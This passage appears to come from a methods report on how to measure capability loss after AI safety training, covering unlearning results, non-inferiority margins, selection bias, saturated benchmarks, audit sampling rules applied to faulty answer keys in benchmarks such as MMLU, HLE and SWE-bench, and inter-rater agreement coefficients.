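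Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on high-end processors, so the researchers trained only one model per condition. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain the large losses, so they are real for these models. But it is unknown whether a model trained again on the same data would lose as much.

### Unlearning

Many unlearning methods build on gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the model less likely to produce the text it should forget. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *CALIBURN* that gradient ascent penalises all of that text equally, including words unrelated to the dangerous content, and so risks damaging general knowledge. Developers therefore usually train on a second set of texts at the same time to preserve what the model should keep, and often use MMLU to check whether this worked. Negative preference optimisation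 (NPO) is a gentler method that treats the unwanted text like the rejected answer in DPO.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, taught two reasoning models the biographies of 60 fictional authors and then applied NPO to remove them. As a sanity check, they also asked 60 general questions on topics such as capitals and chemical symbols. The Qwen-based model with 7 billion parameters answered 43 correctly before unlearning, 37 after 100 training steps, 29 after 400 and 28 after 1,600.

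The drop from 43 to 28 correct answers is statistically significant no matter which questions each version got right. In the worst case, the model would have lost 32 correct answers and gained 17, which gives a p value of 0.04. Some of the mistakes were also strange. For example, when asked for the largest mammal, the model named one of the fictional authors.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.72, or from 47 right answers to 43. Li and colleagues call this "roughly noise level", and they are right that the test can't distinguish the drop from chance. Even if the model lost four answers and gained none, the p value would be 0.125. With 60 questions, the two-sided test can't give a significant result unless the net change is at least 6 questions, or 10 percentage points.

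This does not establish that Llama kept its general knowledge. If the versions disagreed on 20% of the questions, the 95% interval would run from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 18. Li and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their paper is about detecting leftover memories, and they say that NPO is not fit for deployment in their setting. NPO also failed to remove the biographies from Llama, so the small loss was measured for an intervention that did not work.

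### The losses that published tests can exclude

Northen and Wang make the clearest numerical claim. They consider it a safety benefit if a model values biological systems, so they fine-tuned two models of about 3 billion parameters on scientific papers about biological solutions to engineering problems. They report that all benchmark scores stayed "well within ±2.5%" of the original. The largest change was in Llama 3.2 3B's ARC-Easy score, which fell from 0.753 to 0.729. That drop is 2.4 percentage points, just inside the stated range, but it is 3.2% of the original score.

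For each claim below, the tightest margin is the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors, as before. Any larger loss is hard to reconcile with the data. None of the papers reports discordance on these tests, so the table gives the margin for assumed rates of 10% and 20%. The ARC, MMLU and IFEval counts assume the usual full test sets, except for the 1,400 MMLU questions in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

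| Model and test | Items | Measured loss | Tightest margin at 10% discordance | Tightest margin at 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Llama, general questions | 60 | 6.7 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sun and colleagues: Qwen, SFT then DPO with projection, IFEval | 541 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Sun and colleagues: the same model, MMLU | 1,400 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko: Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
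| Northen and Wang: Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Northen and Wang: the same model, MMLU | 14,042 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Tice and colleagues: good examples in last tenth, MMLU | 14,042 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

All losses and margins are in percentage points. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats the questions as unrelated and the scoring as perfect.

Northen and Wang's MMLU result is good evidence of preserved capability because it rules out a loss of more than 0.8 points even at 20% discordance. Their ARC-Easy result does not show that the loss is less than 2.5 points. At 10% discordance, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 1.1 to 3.7 points. But they made ten comparisons, five for each model, and most of the other scores changed by less than a point. At 20% discordance, it would be only moderately surprising for chance alone to produce one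 change as large as the ARC-Easy loss among ten comparisons.

Sun and colleagues claim only that their method balances safety and utility better than the alternatives, not that it avoids all loss. In the two rows for Qwen, whether projection reduced the loss depended on the benchmark. On IFEval, the model lost 2 of 541 prompts with projection, a clear improvement on the 67 it lost without it. On MMLU, it lost 40 of 1,400 questions with projection and 19 without.

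Only the 60-question test was too small to support much of a conclusion. On the larger tests, more items would not help show that capability was preserved, because the measured losses of 3 to 6 points already exceed a 2-point margin. The problem is that the papers used words such as "slight" and "minimal" instead of stating a margin.

### Averages that hide a loss

In Tice and colleagues' model with good examples throughout, two benchmarks fell by 11 points each and account for more than two thirds of the fall in the average. IFEval, which tests instruction following, did not change. The average fall is therefore larger than the loss in instruction following and much smaller than the loss in physical common sense.

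A gain on one benchmark can also offset losses on others in an average. The average change across the five benchmarks is positive for all four of Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models because TruthfulQA rose by 9 to 14 points. Without TruthfulQA, it is negative for three of the four. Readers can see this because the paper reports each benchmark separately. The truthfulness gain may well be a benefit of the training, but it doesn't help a user whose science questions now get worse answers.

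Averages of relative changes are even harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues summarise each model with an "average gain" over all ten benchmarks, including the four on safety. The published values match the result of dividing each change by the original score and then averaging the ten results. A small change on a benchmark with a very low original score therefore has a large effect on the average.

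For Llama trained with SFT and then DPO, both with projection, the average gain is 33.0%. The score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 1.90% to 3.28%, which adds 7.3 percentage points to the average. The IFEval score fell from 67.3% to 57.7%, which subtracts 1.4 percentage points. The 1.4-point gain on SimpleQA therefore affects the average about five times as much as the 9.6-point loss on IFEval. More than half of the average gain comes from one safety benchmark, WildChat, on which the share of toxic requests refused rose from 15.8% to 45.8%.

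By the same measure, plain DPO on Llama shows an average gain of 4.5%, even though it lowered the model's IFEval score by 26 points. Sun and colleagues warn readers not to draw conclusions from the average alone, and they report every score. But readers can easily miss the warning because the abstract gives only the averages.

### Settings chosen on the reported score

Safety training has many adjustable settings, such as how long to train. If developers try several and keep the one with the best utility score, part of that score will usually be luck. Suppose four settings are equally good, the test has 541 items, and any two of the resulting models disagree on 10% of them. On average, the highest scorer will be about 1 point above its true level. Retesting it on the same items would repeat much of that luck.

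Selection also biases a search for the strongest intervention that causes no capability loss. Suppose five settings each have a true loss of 1 point, and the standard error of each measured loss is also 1 point. Each setting has a 16% chance of showing no loss. If the errors were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the five showed no loss. The actual chance is somewhat lower because all five are compared with the same original model.

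An experiment outside safety illustrates such a search. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model to write shorter solutions. They report that one of the seven versions in their results used 54.6% less text "without any loss in performance". They scored all seven on MATH-500 and on two recent years of the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

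The chosen version scored 29.2% on the 2024 problems, compared with 30.0% for the original, and beat the original on the other two tests. One more round of the same training cut the 2024 score to 14.6%. The reported version was therefore the most efficient one before performance clearly declined. Zhu and colleagues averaged eight answers to each problem, which reduces noise from variation among answers, but 30 problems are still too few to rule out a loss of several points. A fresh set of problems would have given a fairer estimate of the chosen version's performance.

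The effect of selection is harder to judge in Sun and colleagues' study. They compared reference sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples, using benchmarks that also appear in their main results. The IFEval scores for Qwen with DPO were 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4, respectively. These scores show no steady trend, so much of the variation is probably noise. They settled on 200 examples, which did not give the best IFEval score, so there is no sign that they chose the size to maximize that score.

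An inconsistency in the same paper shows how the choice of run could change a conclusion. The original Qwen model scored 88.8 on HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. For SFT with projection, the main results show a gain, to 90.0, but other tables show a loss, to 87.1. The comparison of reference sets lists 90.0 for the run with 150 examples and 87.1 for the standard run with 200, so the inconsistency may be a copying error. The StrongReject scores for the two runs are mixed up in the same way, but they differ by only 0.06 points.

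Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's comparison of training settings has a related limit. Across 11 variants, the number of refused harmless prompts ranged from 2 to 7 out of 100, and the chosen variant refused 4. A test comparing it with a variant that refused 7 can't give a p value below 0.25, so it can't show that either refuses less.

Developers can avoid selection bias by choosing the settings on one set of items and reporting the score on another. If they have only one benchmark, they can split it at random, keeping related items in the same half. The half used for the reported score must have enough items for the margin on its own.

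### Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark is saturated when the model gets nearly everything right. Its score may then change little when the model becomes noticeably weaker, because the model can still answer most of the easy questions.

The logistic model, a standard model of test scores, shows the size of the effect. It sets the log-odds of a right answer equal to the AI model's skill minus the question's difficulty. The table takes the drop in skill that lowers a score from 80% to 78% and applies it to easier and harder tests, assuming all questions in a test are equally difficult. The item counts are for a one-sided statistical test with 80% power and use Wang's rule of thumb that the variance is about *p*(1 − *p*).

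| Score before | Score after the same drop in skill | Items needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.0% | about 1,700 |
| 80% | 78.0% | about 2,500 |
| 98% | 97.75% | about 19,000 |
| 2% | 1.78% | about 24,000 |

The last row shows the opposite problem, a test so hard that the model's score has little room to fall. Several of the utility tables include such tests. Llama's original score on SimpleQA was 1.9%, so the largest possible loss was 1.9 points. On PopQA, none of Tice and colleagues' models scored above 11%. Adding these benchmarks to a utility average makes it less sensitive to damage, even though it appears to cover more skills.

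On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing. Llama scored 22.9% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. After DPO it scored 23.6%, while the same training lowered its instruction-following score by 26 points. Llama had shown no knowledge on GPQA before the training, so the test could hardly have revealed a loss of knowledge. A score can still fall well below guessing if the model stops giving usable answers, which may explain why one variant of the training produced a score of 10.3%.

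Guessing also shrinks losses above the floor. Each PIQA question has two options, so a model that doesn't know the answer is right half the time. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

By this formula, a model that scores 66% knows 32% of the answers, and one that scores 55% knows 10%. The 11-point fall in Tice and colleagues' model would then be a 22-point loss in knowledge. Lucky guesses shrink the measured loss in the same way as an unreliable scorer's mistakes. The measured loss is 0.5 times the true loss with two options and 0.75 times with four. The formula is only approximate because real models also have partial knowledge, but a 2-point margin on a two-option test allows a loss of about 4 points in what the model knows.

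For a utility test, a developer should therefore prefer benchmarks on which the original model scores well above guessing and well below 100%. A benchmark that suits one generation of models may be saturated for the next, so the developer should recheck the choice each time.

### Statistics for the gain but not for the loss

Bean and colleagues found a shortage of statistical tests in benchmark articles, and it may be worse for utility scores than for safety scores. The experiments above are too few to establish a general pattern, but none of the five before-and-after utility tables gives a confidence interval, even where the same paper analyses its main result carefully.

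Li and colleagues calculated intervals for the share of biographies that survived unlearning, resampling by author, but for the 60 general questions they gave only counts. Tice and colleagues put error bars on their misalignment rates but not on their capability scores. The error bars show how much the rates varied across eight ways of presenting the questions, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

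Northen and Wang tested whether their training changed each model's preference for biological solutions. They used a paired test on 50 prompts, corrected the p values for testing two models, and found a significant shift in both. The same paired approach would have worked on the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions, where Llama's score fell by 2.4 points, but there they reported only the two scores and the difference.

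## Audits of answer keys and the sampling rules behind them

A benchmark scores each answer against a key, and keys contain mistakes. In some well-known benchmarks, auditors have found faults in a third or more of the items. Few developers have time to check thousands of answers before testing a safety intervention. Financial auditors also lack the time to check every invoice, and their rules for how many to check apply to test items almost unchanged.

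### How auditors size a sample

*AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States. It covers cases such as checking how often a company pays invoices without the required approval. Before drawing a sample, the auditor sets a tolerable error rate, the highest rate they can accept in the whole set. They also estimate the likely error rate and decide how much risk of wrongly accepting a bad set to allow. These three quantities correspond to the margin, the estimated true loss and the false positive rate in a non-inferiority test.

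The standard mentions a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence. It mentions 5% to 10% for the risk of wrongly accepting. It prescribes no formula for the sample size. The UK standard, from the audit regulator FRC, also requires only a sample large enough to reduce the risk "to an acceptably low level".

Probability theory supplies the number. If a share *r* of all items is wrong, a random item is sound with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* random items are all sound with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants this probability to be at most 5% when *r* equals the tolerable rate. Solving for *n* gives the zero-error rule:

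*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

| Tolerable error rate | Items to check, all of which must be sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of items needed is always close to 3 divided by the tolerable error rate. A US regulation that the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces uses the first row. For a confidence level of 95%, an expected error rate of zero and a tolerable rate of 10%, it specifies 29 items from any population of 66 or more.

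### When the sample contains errors

An auditor who finds one error in 59 items can no longer rule out a 5% error rate, though the key may still be good. Ruling out that rate takes 93 items if the auditor finds one error and 124 if the auditor finds two. These are the smallest samples in which a key with a 5% error rate would show that few errors at most 5% of the time.

The PCAOB's example has a tolerable error rate of 5% and a sample of 60. The auditor may accept if the sample has no errors, but if it has two or more, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be too high. The example doesn't cover a single error. By the same arithmetic, one error in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.7%, so a strict auditor would not accept.

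The expected error rate matters because an audit can also reject a good key. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 59 contains at least one error 45% of the time. An audit that uses a larger sample and allows a few errors is much less likely to reject such a key.

| Items checked | Errors allowed | Chance that a key with 1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
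| 153 | 3 | 93% |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. Extending the sample to 93 items after finding one error in the first 59 gives a bad key a second chance to pass. If the key's true error rate is 5%, this raises the risk of accepting it from 5% to about 7.5%. Kotawala's evaluators who kept testing until they liked the result had the same problem.

After the check, the auditor can report the highest plausible error rate given the sample, just as a developer can report the tightest margin. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from the American accountants' guide to audit sampling, lists these limits. For 200 items, the limit is 1.5% with no errors, 2.4% with one and 3.2% with two.

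*VeRA* (2026), which generates new variants of competition mathematics problems, applies the rule to test items. Experts checked 209 generated variants and found no errors, which puts an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate. But the same program computes the answers for all variants in a family, so one bug could make several answers wrong. A cautious audit therefore counts each of the 149 families once, which raises the limit to 2.0%.

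All these figures assume that the checker recognises every error. The PCAOB calls the possibility that an auditor overlooks one "nonsampling risk", and notes that it remains even if the auditor examines every item. If a checker misses one error in five, 59 clean items rule out only error rates of about 6.2% or more, and ruling out a rate of 5% takes 74 clean items.

### A benchmark with 500 items

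The zero-error rule assumes an infinitely large set of items. In a benchmark of 500, each item the auditor checks and finds sound leaves fewer items that could be wrong. Suppose that 25 of the 500 answers (5%) are wrong. The first item drawn is sound with probability 475/500, the second with probability 474/499, and so on. The product of these fractions is the chance of finding no errors. It is 5.03% after 55 items and 4.7% after 56, so 56 items are enough to bring it below 5%.

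| Tolerable error rate | Wrong answers out of 500 | Large set | 500-item benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 59 | 56 |
| 2% | 10 | 149 | 129 |
| 1% | 5 | 299 | 225 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 1,497 | 475 |

At a tolerable error rate of 5%, the size of the benchmark hardly affects how many answers an auditor has to check. At 1%, the auditor has to check nearly half of a 500-item benchmark, so it may be simpler to check everything. Being 95% sure that the benchmark contains no wrong answers requires checking 475 of the 500.

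### Groups of items and the value of an item

An auditor can often do better than a simple random sample by dividing the set into groups, or strata, and sampling each one. The international auditing standard, ISA 530, explains why in an appendix that Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling* quotes. If the items within each group resemble each other, a smaller sample gives the same assurance. The auditor then estimates the errors in each group separately and adds them up:

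overall error rate = sum of (group's share of all items × error rate in the group's sample).

Suppose a benchmark has 900 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and an auditor checks the answer key for 50 of each. If one history answer and ten chemistry answers are wrong, the sample's error rate is 11%. The estimated error rate for the whole benchmark is only 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, because chemistry makes up half of the sample but a tenth of the benchmark.

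Auditors can't estimate a group's error rate precisely if they check only a few of its items. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, reports an audit of 150 of its 959 items that found one problem. The annotators checked only 15 questions from each of two groups of 200 and found no problems, but the error rate in either group could still plausibly be as high as 18%. They also took the source facts as correct and checked only whether each text followed the intended construction, so checking more items in this way would not have revealed a false fact.

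Financial auditors often sample invoices in proportion to their value, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be drawn as a $1,000 one. If 59 such draws turn up no errors, the zero-error rule lets the auditor be 95% confident that faulty invoices make up less than 5% of the total value, rather than less than 5% of the number of invoices.

Test items differ in how much they matter to a claim. If the developer averages scores by subject, a question in a subject with few questions counts for more than one in a subject with many. An auditor could also weight items by the number of real requests that resemble them, or by the harm a wrong answer would do, so that a question about drug doses counts for more than one about film history. For a comparison between two versions of a model, the natural measure is whether correcting an item's answer key can change the difference between their scores.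 If both versions gave the same answer, a correction changes both scores equally, so the item has no weight in the comparison.

### What audits found in random samples

MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in most of the utility tables above, has 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each subject, and 14 experts checked all 5,700. The experts marked a question as faulty if it or its options were unclear, if no option or more than one was correct, or if the answer key had the wrong option. They consulted the question's original source when they could find it.

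More than 9% of the sampled MMLU questions were faulty. The estimate for all of MMLU, weighted by subject size, was 6.49%, so the larger subjects must have lower fault rates on average. Virology was the worst, with faults in 57% of its sampled questions, including a wrong answer key for about a third of them. With 100 questions sampled per subject, a subject meets a tolerable fault rate of 5% if its sample contains at most one fault.

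Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors change which models rank highest. In Virology, one version of Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place on all questions to joint first on the sound ones. But only 43 of the sampled Virology questions were sound, and the scores of the ten models compared correspond to 37 to 40 right answers. One more right answer was enough to move a model from fifth place to first, so the change in rank is weak evidence for this claim.

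Another result probably has a different cause. GPT-4 scored 0.91 on all questions about human sexuality and 0.43 on the sound ones. If both scores came from the same test, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, a larger share than in any subject. The scores on all questions apparently came from a separate evaluation project, so the prompts or the rule for reading answers may have differed.

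A more recent random audit found a much higher error rate in BIRD, which tests whether models can turn plain-language questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in such benchmarks, reviewed 200 of BIRD's 1,534 development tasks by hand and judged 68 faulty, or 34%. The 95% interval for the full set is about 28% to 41%, or roughly 430 to 630 tasks. The BIRD team's November 2025 update changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks.

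The researchers found no significant difference between their sample and the full set in difficulty or in the databases used, and they took this as evidence that the sample was unbiased. A better reason to trust the projection is that they chose the tasks at random.

### What audits found when they covered a whole benchmark

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) reviewed all of them. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged. Two expert teams worked independently to correct faulty items that looked repairable, which led to 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained uncertain.

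The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether their conclusion would change if all the items they could not examine were wrong. Applying this rule to HLE puts the share of items needing correction between 46% and 73%. Even the lower figure is too high for the original benchmark to be reliable. However, neither figure is the share of wrong keys, since some revisions concerned the wording of the question and some may have concerned only the solution.

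Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the original and new versions. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. Some of this rise may come from the method. The experts saw where the models' answers differed from the key, so they were more likely to notice a wrong key there than where the models gave the same wrong answer. Correcting only the keys that differed from the models' answers raises scores.

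FrontierMath is a set of original research-style mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The final count was higher than the first, so a developer who relies on automated flags alone may underestimate the error rate.

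Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores went up but the order of the models stayed broadly similar. Even a very faulty key can rank models fairly well if it penalises them all equally. But measuring a gap of one or two points is harder than preserving the order.

### Why 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified is not faulty

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests as its answer key. A model receives a description of a software problem and writes a fix, which counts as right if it passes the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details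 that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features, and the remaining 7 had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so they are bound to be more common among these tasks than among the other 362. Applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 tasks, which would give 297 faulty ones, assumes that the other 362 are faulty at the same rate. The PCAOB's standard does not allow this, because an auditor may project errors only to the items from which the sample was drawn.

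If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The audit does not provide a useful upper limit because it did not cover the other 362 tasks.

Auditors often check the riskiest items in full and take a random sample of the rest. OpenAI had already checked the riskiest tasks. If engineers had also checked 59 random tasks from the remaining 362 and found no faults, they could have estimated the total number of faulty tasks at between 82 and about 100. Such a sample could also have revealed tests that are too lenient, which a search among failures tends to miss because models pass them easily.

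In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described one person's check of 100 randomly chosen problems from that benchmark, done with help from the AI model Claude. The tests were often too lenient and barely touched the feature in question. One test required a wrong solution, in which an "is not one of" operator behaved like "is one of". One person's AI-assisted check is weaker evidence than a review by six engineers, but choosing the problems at random made it easier to see the faults that help models.

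OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

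OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks the filter passed, so this estimate too is closer to a minimum than a projection. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If the engineers' count is right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, and at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or memory of the published solutions.

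| Benchmark | Items checked | How they were chosen | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 | 100 at random per subject | 6.5% (weighted estimate) |
| BIRD | 200 of 1,534 | at random | 34% (28% to 41%) |
| HLE | all 2,500 | whole set | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | whole set | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 often failed them | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | flagged by a filter | at least 27% or 34% |

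These shares are not directly comparable because each team defined a fault differently. Some teams counted an unclear sentence, while others counted only faults serious enough to spoil the task.

### What a wrong key does to a before-and-after comparison

Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is B, but the answer key lists C. Before the safety change, the model answers B and the scorer marks it wrong. If the new version answers A, the scorer marks that wrong too, so the score doesn't show the loss. If the new version answers C, the scorer records the loss as a gain.

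How often a loss turns into a gain depends on the number of options. When wrong answers are spread evenly over *k* options, a new mistake lands on the wrong key once in *k* − 1 times. If a share *w* of the keys is wrong and the intervention affects those items as much as the others, then

measured loss = true loss × (1 − *w* × *k*/(*k* − 1)).

With two options, a wrong key reverses every verdict on its item, and the formula gives the same shrinkage as the shared scoring errors discussed earlier. When the model writes out its own answer, it will almost never match a wrong key by chance, so the factor is 1 − *w*.

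| Wrong keys | True loss of 2 points, two options | Four options | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.90 |
| 15% | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Other faults can create a false difference between the old and new versions or hide a real one. If a question has two correct options and the key accepts only one, a model that switches between them shows a loss or a gain. A lenient coding test hides a loss when it passes both the old version's complete fix and the new version's incomplete one. A strict test that requires a function name the task never mentioned can register a loss when the new version only chose a different name.

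Memorised answers can also affect scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If a safety intervention weakened this kind of recall, the score would fall even though the model could still program as well as before.

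The formula's most doubtful assumption is that wrong keys are no more common on the items the intervention affects than on other items. A developer who removes dangerous biological knowledge from a model will want to know whether its knowledge of harmless virology has suffered, and Virology has the worst answer key of any MMLU subject. If a third of its keys are wrong, a true loss of 10 points will appear as a loss of about 5.6 points.

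### How many wrong answers a key can contain

If errors are evenly spread through an answer key, even 5% of wrong keys shrinks a measured loss only slightly, so a test with a margin of 2 points does not need a key with far fewer than 2% errors. On a test with written answers, checking 59 random items and finding no errors is enough, and the developer can lower the margin from 2 points to 1.9 to be safe.

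In the worst case, every error in the answer key falls on an item that the model answers correctly before the intervention and incorrectly after it. A key with 5% errors could then hide a loss of 5 points on a test with written answers. On a multiple-choice test, the same loss could appear as a gain of 5 points. To limit the hidden loss to half a point with written answers, the developer would need to show that the error rate is below 0.5%, which requires checking 598 items and finding no errors. A sensible compromise is to check 59 items from the whole test and another 59 from each subject that the intervention is likely to affect.

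### When a smaller corrected test is better

Correcting a key takes expert time, so a developer may have to choose between a large test with known faults and a smaller one without them. On a test with written answers, items with wrong keys mostly contribute nothing to the comparison. Such a test with *N* items and a share *w* of wrong keys is therefore about as precise as one with *N* × (1 − *w*) sound items, if the developer knows *w* and adjusts the margin for it.

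Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items, 30% of them with wrong keys, and a corrected subset of 500. At 10% discordance, the subset supports a margin of 3.5 points with 80% power. The uncorrected test supports a margin of 2.1 points of true loss because it has 1,400 sound items. On precision alone, the corrected subset would be better only if it had more than 1,400 items.

A corrected subset is more useful when wrong keys may be concentrated among the items the intervention affects and the developer doesn't know how many there are. Suppose the large uncorrected test shows a scored loss of at most 1.4 points. The true loss is then at most 2.0 points if 30% of the keys for the affected items are wrong, but could be as high as 3.5 if 60% are. Adding more uncorrected items would narrow the interval but wouldn't show which limit applies. A corrected subset can avoid this problem only if it has enough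 items to test the margin by itself.

The same is true when a model has solved nearly all the soundly scored tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 80.9%, and at most 83.6% of its tasks are sound. Most of the remaining failures could be due to faults in the benchmark, in which case a change in results on those tasks would be weak evidence of a change in programming skill.

Only some existing corrected test sets are large enough for a 2-point margin. At 10% discordance, that margin requires 1,546 items, and HLE-Verified has 1,811 accepted or revised items. The 668 of these that needed no change are enough only for a 3.0-point margin. Gema and colleagues found about 5,200 of the MMLU questions they checked to be sound, which is enough for a 1.1-point margin. Even at 5% discordance, all 338 corrected FrontierMath problems are enough only for a margin of about 3.0 points, and the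 43 in the hardest tier are enough only for 8.5 points.

A developer who has both versions' answers can avoid most of the trade-off by checking only the items on which the answers differ. If the invented thousand-item example were a multiple-choice test, the developer would check the 100 discordant items, plus any of the 158 items failed by both versions on which the two versions chose different options. Correcting the keys for these items gives the same difference in score as correcting all 1,000 keys. Written answers and code need more checking, because two solutions can differ in substance and both pass a lenient test.

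The check has to cover gains as well as losses, because developers tend to look for mistakes in the key when the new version fails. If one key in ten is wrong and the developer drops the faulty items only from the 58 losses, this removes about 6 losses and cuts the net loss from 16 items to 10. Dropping the faulty items from the 42 gains as well removes about 4 gains and makes the net loss 14. Checkers who don't know which version gave which answer cannot favour either one.

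## Studies of human raters: agreement, error and the number of ratings

Developers need people to judge whether a letter reads well, whether advice would have helped the person who asked for it, and whether the model was right to refuse, because an answer key can't. Safety training often changes these qualities by making prose stiffer or refusals more frequent. But raters make mistakes, and they sometimes disagree because they want different things from a model. A claim of preserved helpfulness therefore depends on how large the raters' errors are compared with the margin.

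### Agreement beyond chance

Studies with human raters usually report an agreement coefficient, which measures how much the raters agree beyond chance. Suppose two raters each judge the same 1,000 answers. They agree on 900 of them, and each marks 50 answers (5%) as unhelpful.

| | Rater B: helpful | Rater B: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: helpful | 900 | 50 |
| Rater A: unhelpful | 50 | 0 |

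Raw agreement is 90%, yet the raters never picked the same unhelpful answer. Cohen's kappa detects this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Two raters who each marked a random 5% of answers as unhelpful would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of answers. The observed agreement was 90.0%, so kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is (0.900 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

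Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>.

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the answers. In the example, α = 1 − 0.100/0.095, which is again about −0.05. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a gap of four points should count more than a gap of one.

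Both coefficients depend on how good the raters are and on how common unhelpful answers are. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, list this sensitivity to skewed labels among the existing criticisms of such measures. The next table shows how large the effect is for two raters who each independently misjudge a random 5% of answers.

| Answers that are truly unhelpful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
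|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 90.5% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 |

The raters are equally accurate in every row, and by the attenuation formula a true loss of 2 points appears as 1.8 points in every row.

### Where the thresholds of 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Researchers often call agreement good above 0.8 and acceptable above 0.667. These values come from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* (1980), which describes the policy his team followed in an earlier study of television violence. The team reported a variable only if its agreement was above 0.8, and drew only tentative conclusions from variables between 0.667 and 0.8. Jean Carletta's 1996 article on kappa brought the convention into language research. The thresholds were one team's working rule, and nobody derived them from the size of the difference a study had to detect.

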